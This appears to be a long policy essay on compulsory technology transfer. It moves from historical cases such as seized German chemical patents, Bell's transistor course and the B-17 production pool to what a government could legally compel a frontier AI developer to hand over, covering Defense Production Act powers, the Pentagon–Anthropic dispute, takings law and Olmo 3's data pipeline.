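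The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired both the patents and the machinery of Bayer's American business, but the German supervisors had been jailed or deported, and nobody left could run the machines. Moser and Voena quote a history of the aspirin business which reports that Winthrop could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. Bayer had lost its patents and factory, but its staff still knew how to make the drugs, and in 1923 Winthrop's parent company agreed to give Bayer half of Winthrop's profits in return for manufacturing help.

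Du Pont already had the right to use the German dye patents, but in 1921 it also brought over several chemists from German dye companies at high salaries. Four of them travelled together, carrying a trunk of drawings and formulas. Dutch officials seized the trunk on the way, and prosecutors in Cologne issued warrants for the chemists' arrest. The salaries suggest that Du Pont thought it needed knowledge the patents didn't provide.

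The hiring also makes the estimates harder to interpret. Moser and Voena found that a licence held by Du Pont raised Du Pont's patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another firm. They take this as a sign that the company learned by making the products. But the German chemists probably worked in the same fields that Du Pont had licensed, so they may account for some of the effect. The study also counts patents, and a firm can patent a new dye without being able to make it cheaply or well.

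### Copying the files of German industry

The Allies took far more in 1945 than they had after the First World War. Investigators visited German factories and laboratories, questioned the staff and microfilmed millions of pages of records. Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* quotes the historian Douglas O'Reagan, who calls this "the largest-scale technology transfer program in history". The American and British reports held by the Imperial War Museums cover fields from mining and textiles to domestic appliances and medicines, and include notes on the interrogation of German scientists and technicians. The US Department of Commerce sold copies of such reports to any company that wanted them.

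O'Reagan's *Taking Nazi Technology*, which draws on the archives of these programmes, concludes that companies made little use of the papers without people who could explain them, and that technology transfer cannot succeed without such people. Officials at the time had begun to call the missing knowledge "know-how". Malone, in *Book Review*, recommends the book as a corrective to the way governments now talk about stolen intellectual property as a threat to national security.

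This is weaker evidence than Moser and Voena's, because O'Reagan had no comparison group. A company that profited from a free German report had little reason to say so and would leave few traces in an archive. American industry was also ahead of Germany's in many fields by 1945, and some reports may have gone unread because they contained nothing American engineers needed. John Gimbel, who studied the same programmes in 1990, valued them much more highly and thought an estimate of $10 billion was not far wrong. The two views are partly compatible, since a file can be worth far more to the company that wrote it than to an outsider.

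The recipients' circumstances also differed widely, as O'Reagan's conference abstract *Stealing Nazi Science* points out. It describes Operation Paperclip, which brought Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers to the United States, as a small part of a much larger set of programmes. France hired a group of jet-engine designers from BMW and kept them working together. They ran a new engine, the Atar, in 1948, and its descendants powered French fighters for decades.

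In October 1946 the Soviet Union forcibly moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, most of them in a single night. The rocket engineers among them helped launch V-2 rockets in 1947, and a Soviet-built copy flew successfully the following year. Soviet engineers then kept the Germans away from new Soviet designs, and the government sent most of them home in the early 1950s.

Conscripted German experts evidently helped Soviet engineers copy a rocket that already existed. The Soviet engineers could check what the Germans told them against captured hardware, and had already worked beside some of them in Germany for more than a year. Both would have made it harder for an unwilling expert to mislead them. Few governments today would be willing to conscript experts this way.

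### Bell's transistor course

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor in 1947. Its parent company offered to license the patents, and in April 1952 Bell held a course of just over a week for the licensees. Each company paid $25,000 in advance royalties to attend. More than a hundred engineers from about forty companies heard lectures on how to make transistors and toured the factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing company, made them. Bell then wrote up the lectures in two thick volumes that became known as "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

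One of the students was Texas Instruments, then a small company that made equipment for oil exploration and the navy. It was making transistors by about the end of the year. The course helped it reproduce what Bell already made, but it went further with the help of Gordon Teal, whom it hired from Bell, where he had worked out how to grow suitable crystals. In 1954 it became the first company to sell silicon transistors.

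The Japanese company that later became Sony took a licence after the course had ended. It had the book, and in early 1954 it sent an engineer, Kazuo Iwama, to visit American factories for about three months. Iwama described what he saw in long letters home, and by the time he returned his colleagues had made a working transistor. But at first only about five per cent of the company's transistors were good enough for a radio. The book, the visits and a capable team enabled the company to make a transistor within months, but it still had to learn how to make them reliably.

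Bell had its own reasons to teach well. The US government had been suing it for monopoly since 1949, and open licensing was good evidence for its defence. Bell also wanted transistors for its telephone network and stood to gain if other companies made them better or cheaper. In Arora's model of licensing, Bell corresponds to a licensor that loses little by creating a rival.

### The free licences of 1956

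The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. It also had to supply licensees with technical information, including some documents, for a reasonable fee, but it did not have to give another course.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and compared how many later inventions built on each group. They found that the decree produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The 2017 working version puts the overall increase at 17 per cent and attributes it mainly to young and small companies.

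These companies belonged to an electronics industry that already had the skills to use Bell's patents, whereas American dye makers in 1919 often lacked the skills to use the patents licensed to them. Missing know-how is a less likely explanation for the lack of any effect in telecommunications, because equipment makers there had at least as much relevant skill as anyone else. Bell's local telephone companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, so a compulsory licence was of little use to an inventor with a better switch, who had almost nobody to sell it to.

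### Three companies and one bomber

By 1941 the US Army wanted more B-17 bombers than Boeing could build. *Pooling Scheme*, a newspaper report of 30 June 1941 on Papers Past, described a reportedly unprecedented arrangement for Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed's subsidiary Vega to pool their facilities to make the aircraft. A joint committee, called BDV after the companies' initials, coordinated the work. According to the World War 2 Database, the committee provided example aircraft and blueprints and tracked every modification so that field crews could service the bombers properly.

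Engineers also travelled between the factories. A press photograph from the time, held by the Detroit Public Library, shows Douglas engineers and production experts studying a B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant before Douglas began assembly at a new factory in Long Beach, California. According to the same press release, Boeing was building Douglas's Boston attack bombers for Britain. Each company therefore needed drawings and answers from the other, which gave both a reason to help.

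Douglas and Vega delivered their first B-17s in the summer of 1942, about a year after the announcement. Douglas had to finish its factory during that time. Boeing, Douglas and Vega built 12,731 of the bombers in total, according to Boeing. Douglas and Vega made 5,750 of these, or 45 per cent.

The aircraft still needed some fitting by hand. Factories shipped some parts without holes, such as the fairings that cover the joint between wing and body, and workers drilled them to match each aircraft, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). The design also changed throughout the war. A single delivery of drawings would have been out of date within months, so the committee's continuing work on modifications was as important as its first blueprints.

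Ford had a harder time with another bomber, the B-24. In 1941 it sent about 200 people to the San Diego factory of the designer, Consolidated, and found that Consolidated's drawings did not suit Ford's mass-production methods. Ford's staff redrew the aircraft and designed thousands of special tools. The first complete B-24 left Ford's Willow Run factory in the autumn of 1942, but large-scale production took at least another year. In its best month of 1944, Ford built more than 400.

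Ford knew more about mass production than any aircraft company, but it had little recent experience of aircraft. Douglas had been building large metal aeroplanes for years, and its engineers would have understood most of a Boeing drawing at first sight. Ford had also chosen to change how the aircraft was made, as Dayton-Wright had with the DH-4. Those changes helped later, but they account for part of Ford's slow start, so not all of the delay came from missing know-how.

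### Buying Power Jets

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, and a few partners founded Power Jets, a small British company, in 1936 to develop his jet engine. The government began to spread the technology long before it took over the company. In 1940 it chose the car maker Rover to manufacture Whittle's engine. Rover had access to Power Jets' drawings and could talk to its engineers, but the two companies quarrelled over who controlled the design. Rover made changes that Whittle opposed, and by the end of 1942 it had not put the engine into production.

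Rolls-Royce took over the work at the start of 1943 and sharply increased testing hours. Its staff got on well with Whittle and already understood compressors, because they designed the superchargers that force air into piston engines. Jet fighters powered by the engine entered service in July 1944.

The American company General Electric also learned quickly. Britain sent it a Whittle engine, drawings and a small team from Power Jets in October 1941, and General Electric ran its own version of the engine the following April. It too had a head start because it made turbine-driven superchargers for American bombers.

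In spring 1944 the government bought Power Jets for £135,500 and merged it with a state research group. Whittle had proposed nationalising the whole jet-engine industry and objected when the minister, Stafford Cripps, took only his company. The shareholders sold under heavy pressure. On paper, the state now held everything Power Jets had, including its patents, files, workshops and contracts.

The established engine makers did not want a state-owned competitor, and the government decided to confine the new organisation to research, so it no longer designed or built engines. Whittle resigned from its board in January 1946, and many of his senior engineers, who had joined to do that work, left soon afterwards.

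Britain's jet industry did not collapse when they left, because Rolls-Royce and other manufacturers had already learned what they needed. The takeover is a poor test of whether a state can run a seized company, since the government itself chose to end the work. But it does show how quickly a government that buys a technology company can lose the staff, who are the most useful part of the purchase. They can quit, so the government needs to offer them work they want to do.

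### An mRNA vaccine without Moderna

On 21 June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced a centre in South Africa that would develop an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it, according to WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*. These vaccines contain mRNA, a strand of genetic code, inside tiny fat particles. Only Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership had an approved one. Cullinan (2022) reported in *Despite Moderna Withholding Tech Transfer, Afrigen Makes mRNA COVID Vaccine* that WHO asked the companies to share their know-how, but they did not respond.

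Afrigen, the small biotechnology company that led the laboratory work, based its vaccine on Moderna's because Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, so permission was not the main obstacle. The genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine was public, and Afrigen could buy the raw materials. By February 2022, after about two months of work, its scientists had made small laboratory batches.

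They did not know the proportions of the fats, or the conditions for mixing the ingredients and enclosing the mRNA. Petro Terblanche, Afrigen's chief executive, told Cullinan that without help from a company that had already solved these problems, they would have to experiment until they got it right. Martin Friede, who coordinated the project for WHO, estimated that South Africa could have an approved vaccine in 12 to 18 months with full help from a company such as Moderna, but that it would take at least three years without it. Friede was trying to persuade companies to help, so he may have overstated how much time their help would save.

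Afrigen progressed more slowly than its managers had hoped. Terblanche gave November 2022 as the target for a batch fit for human trials, according to The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine*. South Africa's regulator certified the factory to make material for early clinical trials only in May 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *'Failure was Never an Option'*). The factory was the first African facility to get this approval for biological products.

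The vaccine never reached patients. The Medicines Patent Pool, the licensing body that runs the programme with WHO, reports that the vaccine worked in mice, rats, hamsters and monkeys, but that the programme then discontinued clinical development. Officials had warned as early as 2022 that it might come too late for the pandemic. The outcome cannot confirm Friede's three-year figure because nobody tried to finish the vaccine he was talking about.

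Missing know-how explains only some of the delay. The Medicines Patent Pool (2023) also blamed long waits for equipment, a shortage of suitable raw materials and a lack of local technical support from suppliers. Afrigen did not work entirely alone. It arranged to exchange data and visits with US government vaccine researchers, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Afrigen to collaborate with NIAID on mRNA vaccine research*, and Friede told Cullinan that a few smaller companies had offered to share what they knew about larger-scale production.

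Afrigen has since acquired the know-how itself and willingly shares it with the programme's other members through documents, training and practical demonstrations. WHO reports that Afrigen completed the first transfer in September 2024, to Biovac, a vaccine producer in the same city. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *WHO, others plan mRNA vaccine production facilities in 10 countries by 2030* describes an earlier plan for every partner to demonstrate the technology at its own site by December 2026. By October 2026 the programme had completed demonstrations with four of about fifteen planned recipients, and it expected three more by the end of the year. The Medicines Patent Pool cautions that a demonstration does not mean a partner can manufacture.

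### What Europe decided about know-how

The pandemic also led the European Union to write a new law on compulsory licences, which the European Commission proposed in 2023. Legislators had to decide whether a company forced to license its patent in an emergency should also have to explain how to use the invention.

The European Parliament at first wanted to require this. Its legal committee's version, summarised in the Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations*, would have let the Commission order a company to disclose trade secrets where strictly necessary to give the licensee the know-how it needed. The company would have been paid, and the licensee would have had to keep the secrets confidential. EuropaBio (2024), which represents the European biotechnology industry, objected that this would make it harder for companies to protect their inventions.

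Parliament approved the final text in December 2025. As the industry wanted, it imposes no obligation to disclose trade secrets, according to the European Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (2025). It provides for fines on licensees that break the rules but not on patent holders. It also excludes defence products. The EU published the regulation on 30 December 2025, according to EU Reporter's *New rules on compulsory licensing for crisis management* (2026), and it took effect the following month.

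The law's wording on know-how leaves a small gap. The French patent lawyer Milchior (2026) points out that recital 13, in the introduction, rules out any duty to disclose know-how protected as a trade secret. The binding rule, Article 2(3), mentions only trade secrets. Article 13 requires the patent holder and the licensee to "refrain from any actions or omissions that could undermine" the licensing process. Milchior asks whether a licensee could use this duty to demand the know-how without which a patent may be useless.

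The argument looks hard to win for anything the company has kept secret, because courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and legislators considered a duty to disclose and dropped it. It has a better chance for help that involves no secret, such as telling the licensee which of several published methods works best. Even if a court accepted the argument, the regulation gives the Commission no power to fine a company that refused.

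Legislators seem to have expected licensees to bring their own know-how. The compromise text published by the Council of the European Union in June 2025 allows a licence only for a recipient that can exploit the invention swiftly, and mentions facilities, expertise and supply chains as part of this capacity. The licence also expires when the emergency ends. Such a law could help an experienced vaccine maker blocked only by a competitor's patent, but it would have done little for Afrigen, which already had a promise about patents and lacked the method.

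### Comparing the cases

| Case | Carriers the recipient got | Time to produce | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| German chemical patents, from 1919 | Permission; Winthrop also got machines, and Du Pont later hired chemists | Six to nine years before most of the extra invention | About 24 per cent more American patents in the licensed fields |
| German industrial records, from 1945 | Documents, interviews and some machines | No reliable overall figure | Little use of the papers without people, in O'Reagan's judgement |
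| Bell's transistor course, 1952 | Permission, documents, lectures and a factory tour | Less than a year for Texas Instruments | New competitors, one of which soon led in silicon |
| Bell's free licences, 1956 | Permission, and technical information for a fee | Not measured | 17 per cent more follow-on invention, none of it in telecommunications |
| B-17 bomber, 1941 | Drawings, sample aircraft, visits and continuing help | About a year, including work on a new factory | 5,750 aircraft from the two recipients |
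| Power Jets, 1944 | The whole company, until many engineers left | Not tested, because the state stopped building engines | A research body without most of its design team |
| South African vaccine centre, from 2021 | Published data and some outside help | Months for a laboratory batch, nearly five years for a certified factory | A working platform, but no vaccine in human trials |

The recipients that learned directly from the holder's engineers, Douglas, Vega and Texas Instruments, were producing within about a year. Those that started with patents or published data took much longer. The recipients with the most help also tended to be the most capable, so the engineers' help may not explain all of the difference. A small aircraft company comparable to Afrigen, with no large factory, would have needed more than a year even with Boeing's drawings and engineers.

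Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because the technology stays nearly the same. Rover and Rolls-Royce worked on the same engine and could both consult the people who had invented it. Rolls-Royce succeeded where Rover had not because it was already skilled with compressors and had better relations with Whittle. Winthrop, by contrast, had patents and the very machines Bayer had used, but still had to pay for Bayer's help. A recipient evidently needs enough skill of its own to use outside help, but may still need that help badly.

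The holders' motives varied as much as the recipients' skills. Boeing lost almost nothing by teaching Douglas, because the army would buy every bomber either company could build, and the wartime government had other ways to reward or punish manufacturers. The 1917 aircraft pool also depended on a wartime government as the main customer. A company ordered to teach a commercial rival in peacetime would have more to lose than Boeing did, so the B-17 transfer is close to the best result such an order could achieve.

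The time needed to make a first working sample is also a poor predictor of how long the rest of a transfer will take. Afrigen made its first vaccine in about two months, then needed four years to qualify a factory. Sony made a working transistor long before it could manufacture transistors with a good yield. A government that judged progress by the first sample would greatly underestimate the remaining work.

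The chemical patents are the strongest evidence against the view that permission without know-how is worthless. The United States had published these patents when it granted them, so American chemists could already read them before 1917, and the licences added only the right to make and sell what they described. That right gave firms a reason to spend years correcting green indigo and to hire Germans who could tell them what had gone wrong. This work eventually produced the increase in invention that Moser and Voena found. A compulsory licence can therefore start a recipient learning even when it conveys no new information, as long as the government can wait most of a decade.

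## What a government could order an AI developer to hand over

The German chemical patents that American firms licensed after 1919 had been public for years. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rely much more on secrecy than on patents, so a patent licence alone would give a recipient little. The government would have to obtain what the company keeps secret, and it would need a law that allows this.

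### What the company holds

The weights are the easiest item to name in an order. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive.

Training code splits the computation across thousands of chips and keeps them synchronized. Serving code runs the finished model for customers and groups their requests to keep the chips busy. Settings files record the choices made for each run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Run logs record the model's error during training, chip failures and restarts. Logs of abandoned runs and small experiments may be just as useful, if the developer kept them.

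Datasets are far bulkier than weights. The company may have licensed some of the text from publishers or collected it from users, and an order addressed to the company does not remove their rights. Developers also write tests, which consist of questions or tasks and programs to score the answers, and keep many of them private so that no model trains on the answers. Internal reports range from finished papers to remarks in a chat channel, and the staff know which ones turned out to be wrong.

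### Three kinds of insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, examines how developers could protect "algorithmic insights" from theft. These insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Much of what makes an insight easy or hard to steal also affects how well it would transfer under a government order. The paper excludes model weights and raw datasets from its definition and divides the insights by stage.

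Pretraining insights include network designs such as the transformer, the basis of today's language models, and methods of cleaning data at scale. They also include scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as developers add data and computing power. Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits, and scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools and organises its steps.

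The table takes five of the properties that RAND describes and applies them to a transfer order.

| Property | What it means | Consequence for an order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A tuning trick may take two sentences, a training pipeline tens of thousands of lines of code | An inspector would notice a missing pipeline but not a missing sentence |
| Medium | The insight may be in code, documents, messages or people's heads | An order for one medium may get only part of it |
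| Observability | Outsiders can infer some insights from how the product behaves | Officials may not know that an invisible one exists |
| Transferability | Some insights work across many models and types of chip | A recipient with different hardware may be unable to use the others |
| Shelf life | Competitors may overtake or rediscover an insight within weeks, or not for years | A long court case may outlast its value |

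The same insight often exists in several forms. In RAND's example, a company holds a training recipe in code, internal documents and its developers' knowledge. A recipient with only the code could repeat the training run but might not know why the developers chose the recipe's settings. It would need to know that before changing them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak in a casual conversation at a party. This makes theft easier, but it also means that an unwilling company could withhold something very valuable from officials without leaving a gap in the files. The finding rests on the judgement of 20 experts, and nobody has measured how much a real AI company's staff could withhold.

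### Running a model and building the next one

A recipient of a frontier model's weights can run the model immediately and train it further for its own purposes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with the "generative advantage" of an insight, which can improve every later model. Someone who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

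A stolen training recipe is of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A government department that has never trained a large model would have less of this absorptive capacity than a rival developer.

RAND's report gives a figure that helps to show how fast a recipient with only the weights would fall behind. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a recipient that kept using the methods it was given would, after *t* months, need

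2^(*t*/8)

times as much computing power as the leaders to train an equally good model. That is about 2.8 times as much after one year and eight times after two. The real penalty would probably be smaller, because researchers publish some new methods and a capable recipient would find others. The recipient can also read some methods, such as the network's design, from the weights themselves.

An order for the records of a single training run would miss much of the work that led to it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by RAND estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, though the two figures measure different things. A team learns from its experiments which designs to abandon. A government that only wanted to run the model on its own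 computers would not need records of the experiments.

### Powers under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its strongest powers are in Title I, and the simplest is the priority order, which moves the government to the front of a supplier's queue. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that an AI company would have to serve the government first but would give it the same product as everyone else. The government would therefore get to use a model but would not receive the technology behind it.

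The president can also compel a company to accept a contract if he finds it capable of doing the work. Under the allocation power, he can direct "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used these broader powers to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts have rarely tested them. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used allocation since the 1950s.

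Title I also requires the president to make certain findings before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without causing appreciable hardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Computing capacity could meet that test, since a chip can serve only one customer at a time. Weights fit the test badly, because copying them costs almost nothing and they are scarce only because the company refuses to share them.

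The regulations also let a company reject a priority-rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise in either case. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a valid order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Title VII of the Act lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, to make AI developers report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights. Companies had to say who held the weights and how they protected them, but did not have to hand them over. Title VII also lets officials inspect records and premises, take sworn testimony, and require a company to keep records it would not otherwise have kept. Such a requirement could capture some knowledge that is unwritten only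 because nobody had a reason to write it down.

However, officials may gather information only to administer or enforce the Act. They must also keep it confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The power is therefore well suited to finding out what a company has, but is a much weaker basis for giving its training code to a competitor.

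Companies can share technology with each other under a voluntary agreement, which the Act protects from antitrust suits. The president first has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum about military production. An agreement between AI developers could resemble the B-17 committee, except that the developers compete for the same customers.

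None of these powers lets the government seize a copy of the weights. The original Act allowed it to requisition property and settle labour disputes, but Congress let both powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The conscription law still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods the armed forces need, but Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and a court might not apply it to a file.

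### A law renewed for weeks at a time

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, and a defence law passed that December moved their expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On 2 September, the president signed a stopgap spending law (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) that extended the date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The powers were therefore still in force in October, when Trump used the Act to try to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

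During the Defense Production Act's 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but that existing ones continued and agencies could arguably still place orders under them. The Act's expiry alone would not release a company from an order. But the recipient of a technology transfer usually discovers what is missing only after trying to use what it got, and by then officials might have no power to issue a second order. The Act's section on voluntary agreements does not expire with the rest.

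In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit may be weaker than it looks, because the president decides whether to declare a national emergency.

### The Pentagon's two possible demands on Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, under a contract that barred uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on 24 February and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company agreed to those terms by that Friday.

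Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out the next day that the threat could mean two things. The government might want the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused such tasks.

The government could argue that the first demand would leave the product unchanged, since the weights and abilities would be identical, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service it sold, and that it offered nobody a Claude without them. The dispute would then depend on whether the Act can make a company supply something it doesn't normally make. Some federal agencies believe that it can. Baker argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly in the law, and did not. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers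 from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

Retraining looks much more like an order for a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein counters with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, but the FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the comparison only partly helps Anthropic. The company could also argue that choosing how a model responds is expression, which would make forced retraining compelled speech, though courts have not settled that question.

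Neither demand would have transferred the technology. Anthropic would have kept the weights, and nobody at the Pentagon would have learned how to train a model. An order for the weights themselves would require less work than retraining, since the file already exists, but it would cost the company much more. The company would also have a default right to refuse, because a company that sells access to a model does not normally sell the weights. The government would have to persuade the Commerce Department to override that rule, which should be easy, but it might then be difficult to persuade a court that the Act permits it.

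The government never issued the threatened order. After Anthropic refused the terms, the government instead labelled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. It took these steps on 27 February and 3 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Rozenshtein had already noted that it was hard to call a company's technology a security risk while also claiming it was so essential that the government must compel access to it.

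Anthropic sued in two courts. In the summer of 2026, the California court found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to take up the case. These rulings concern the government's right to stop buying from Anthropic, so the limits of the Defense Production Act remain untested.

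In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department thought it had paid for. Whether or not that fear was justified, a department that had it could hardly have relied on the same engineers to retrain the model under orders.

### Engineers can resign

A government can order a company to hand over its knowledge, but employees hold some of that knowledge, and they are free to leave. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and the Supreme Court has struck down state laws that punished workers for quitting. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize certain contracts, but not employment contracts. Congress also provided for a reserve of industry executives who could be called into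 government service, but they have to volunteer.

Courts that will not order people to work for an employer have sometimes barred them from working for a rival. In 1852 an English court barred the singer Johanna Wagner from appearing at a competing theatre but did not order her to sing at the one that had hired her. Such an order does not help a recipient that wants the developer's employees to teach it. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce promises of personal service and voids most agreements that would stop former employees from joining a competitor.

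The government can compel engineers to testify, but testimony conveys facts better than skill. An engineer can state under oath which settings a training run used, but she cannot pass on her sense of when a run is going wrong in a hearing. An order to teach that skill might produce poor lessons, for the same reasons that applied to reluctant companies.

### Paying for secrets

A government with the power to obtain a trade secret may still have to pay for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose the company's test data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Disclosing a secret can destroy its value, because the owner can no longer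 stop others from using it.

The court treated data differently depending on when Monsanto submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978, the law promised confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or revealing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978, Monsanto knew the agency might share its data but submitted it anyway to get permission to sell its products, so it had no such claim for that data. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could sue for compensation but could not block the disclosure in advance.

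If a statute authorised the transfer, the government could take the training code first and argue about the price later, so a dispute over compensation need not delay the transfer. The price could be very high, since the code's value depends on competitors not having it. A government might try to avoid paying by making disclosure a condition of permission to sell AI models. In a 2015 case about raisins, however, the Supreme Court held that the government could not treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a benefit given in exchange for the owner's property. The Court distinguished Monsanto's pesticides because they were dangerous, so a court would have to decide whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to be treated the same way.

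### Matching the powers to the inventory

| What the company holds | Power that could reach it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the finished model | Priority order | The company keeps the model |
| Weights | Compelled contract or allocation | Untested for something the company does not sell |
| Training and serving code, settings | Compelled contract or allocation; inspection | Inspection does not give a competitor the right to use them |
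| Run logs and internal reports | Inspection and required record-keeping | Confidentiality, and compensation if a rival gets them |
| Datasets | Compelled contract or allocation; inspection | Rights of publishers and users |
| Tests | Inspection; possibly a compelled contract | A test loses value if its answers leak |
| Facts that staff know | Sworn testimony | Officials have to know what to ask |
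| Help from staff | Compelled service contract with the company | Staff can resign, and may help badly |
| Staff's judgement and willing effort | None | The government can only make an offer |

A voluntary agreement could cover any of these items, but only if the companies wanted to share them. Congress could give the government more power over the weights, code and records by restoring the requisition power it dropped in 1953. It could do much less about the last row because the Thirteenth Amendment also binds Congress, though the courts have made an exception for military conscription.

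## Data recipes and the repair of training runs

Suppose an order gave the recipient everything an AI developer had recorded about pretraining, but none of the people who did the work. To train a new model, the recipient would have to prepare the data and then keep thousands of processors working for weeks without the model going wrong. Frontier companies publish little about either job. The best evidence comes from smaller developers that release nearly all their files, so any outsider is in roughly the recipient's position.

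### From web pages to training data

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released in late 2025. Most of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers cut 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

The developers first used simple rules to filter out spam, adult sites, pages not in English, and pages that were very short, very long or repetitive. They then removed duplicates, because a model gains little from reading the same text more than a few times. They started with exact copies, then removed nearly identical pages, and finally cut long passages that recurred across the collection.

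| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Original crawl | 252.6 |
| Filtering | 38.8 |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 |
| Cutting repeated passages | 9.7, with 14 per cent less text |

Small classifier programs then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 levels of quality. To decide how much of each to use, the developers trained many tiny models of 30 million weights, each on a different mixture. Their rule of thumb was five models for every category, so 24 topics need about 120. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's scores from its mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. They also limited how often any category could repeat.

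Models this small cannot solve maths problems or write programs, so counting their correct answers would reveal nothing. The developers instead measured how unlikely each model found the correct answer. If a model gives probability *p* to an answer that is *n* bytes long, its score is

−log₂(*p*) / *n*

This number, in bits per byte, falls as the model improves, even while the model still gets every question wrong.

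The computing power for a run grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so training the 120 tiny trial models on 3 billion tokens each would use less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the largest Olmo 3 run. The winning mixture contained a much larger share of science and software text than the web does. In a test on models with a billion weights, it improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte. Only 13 of the 54 individual scores got worse, none by more than 0.035.

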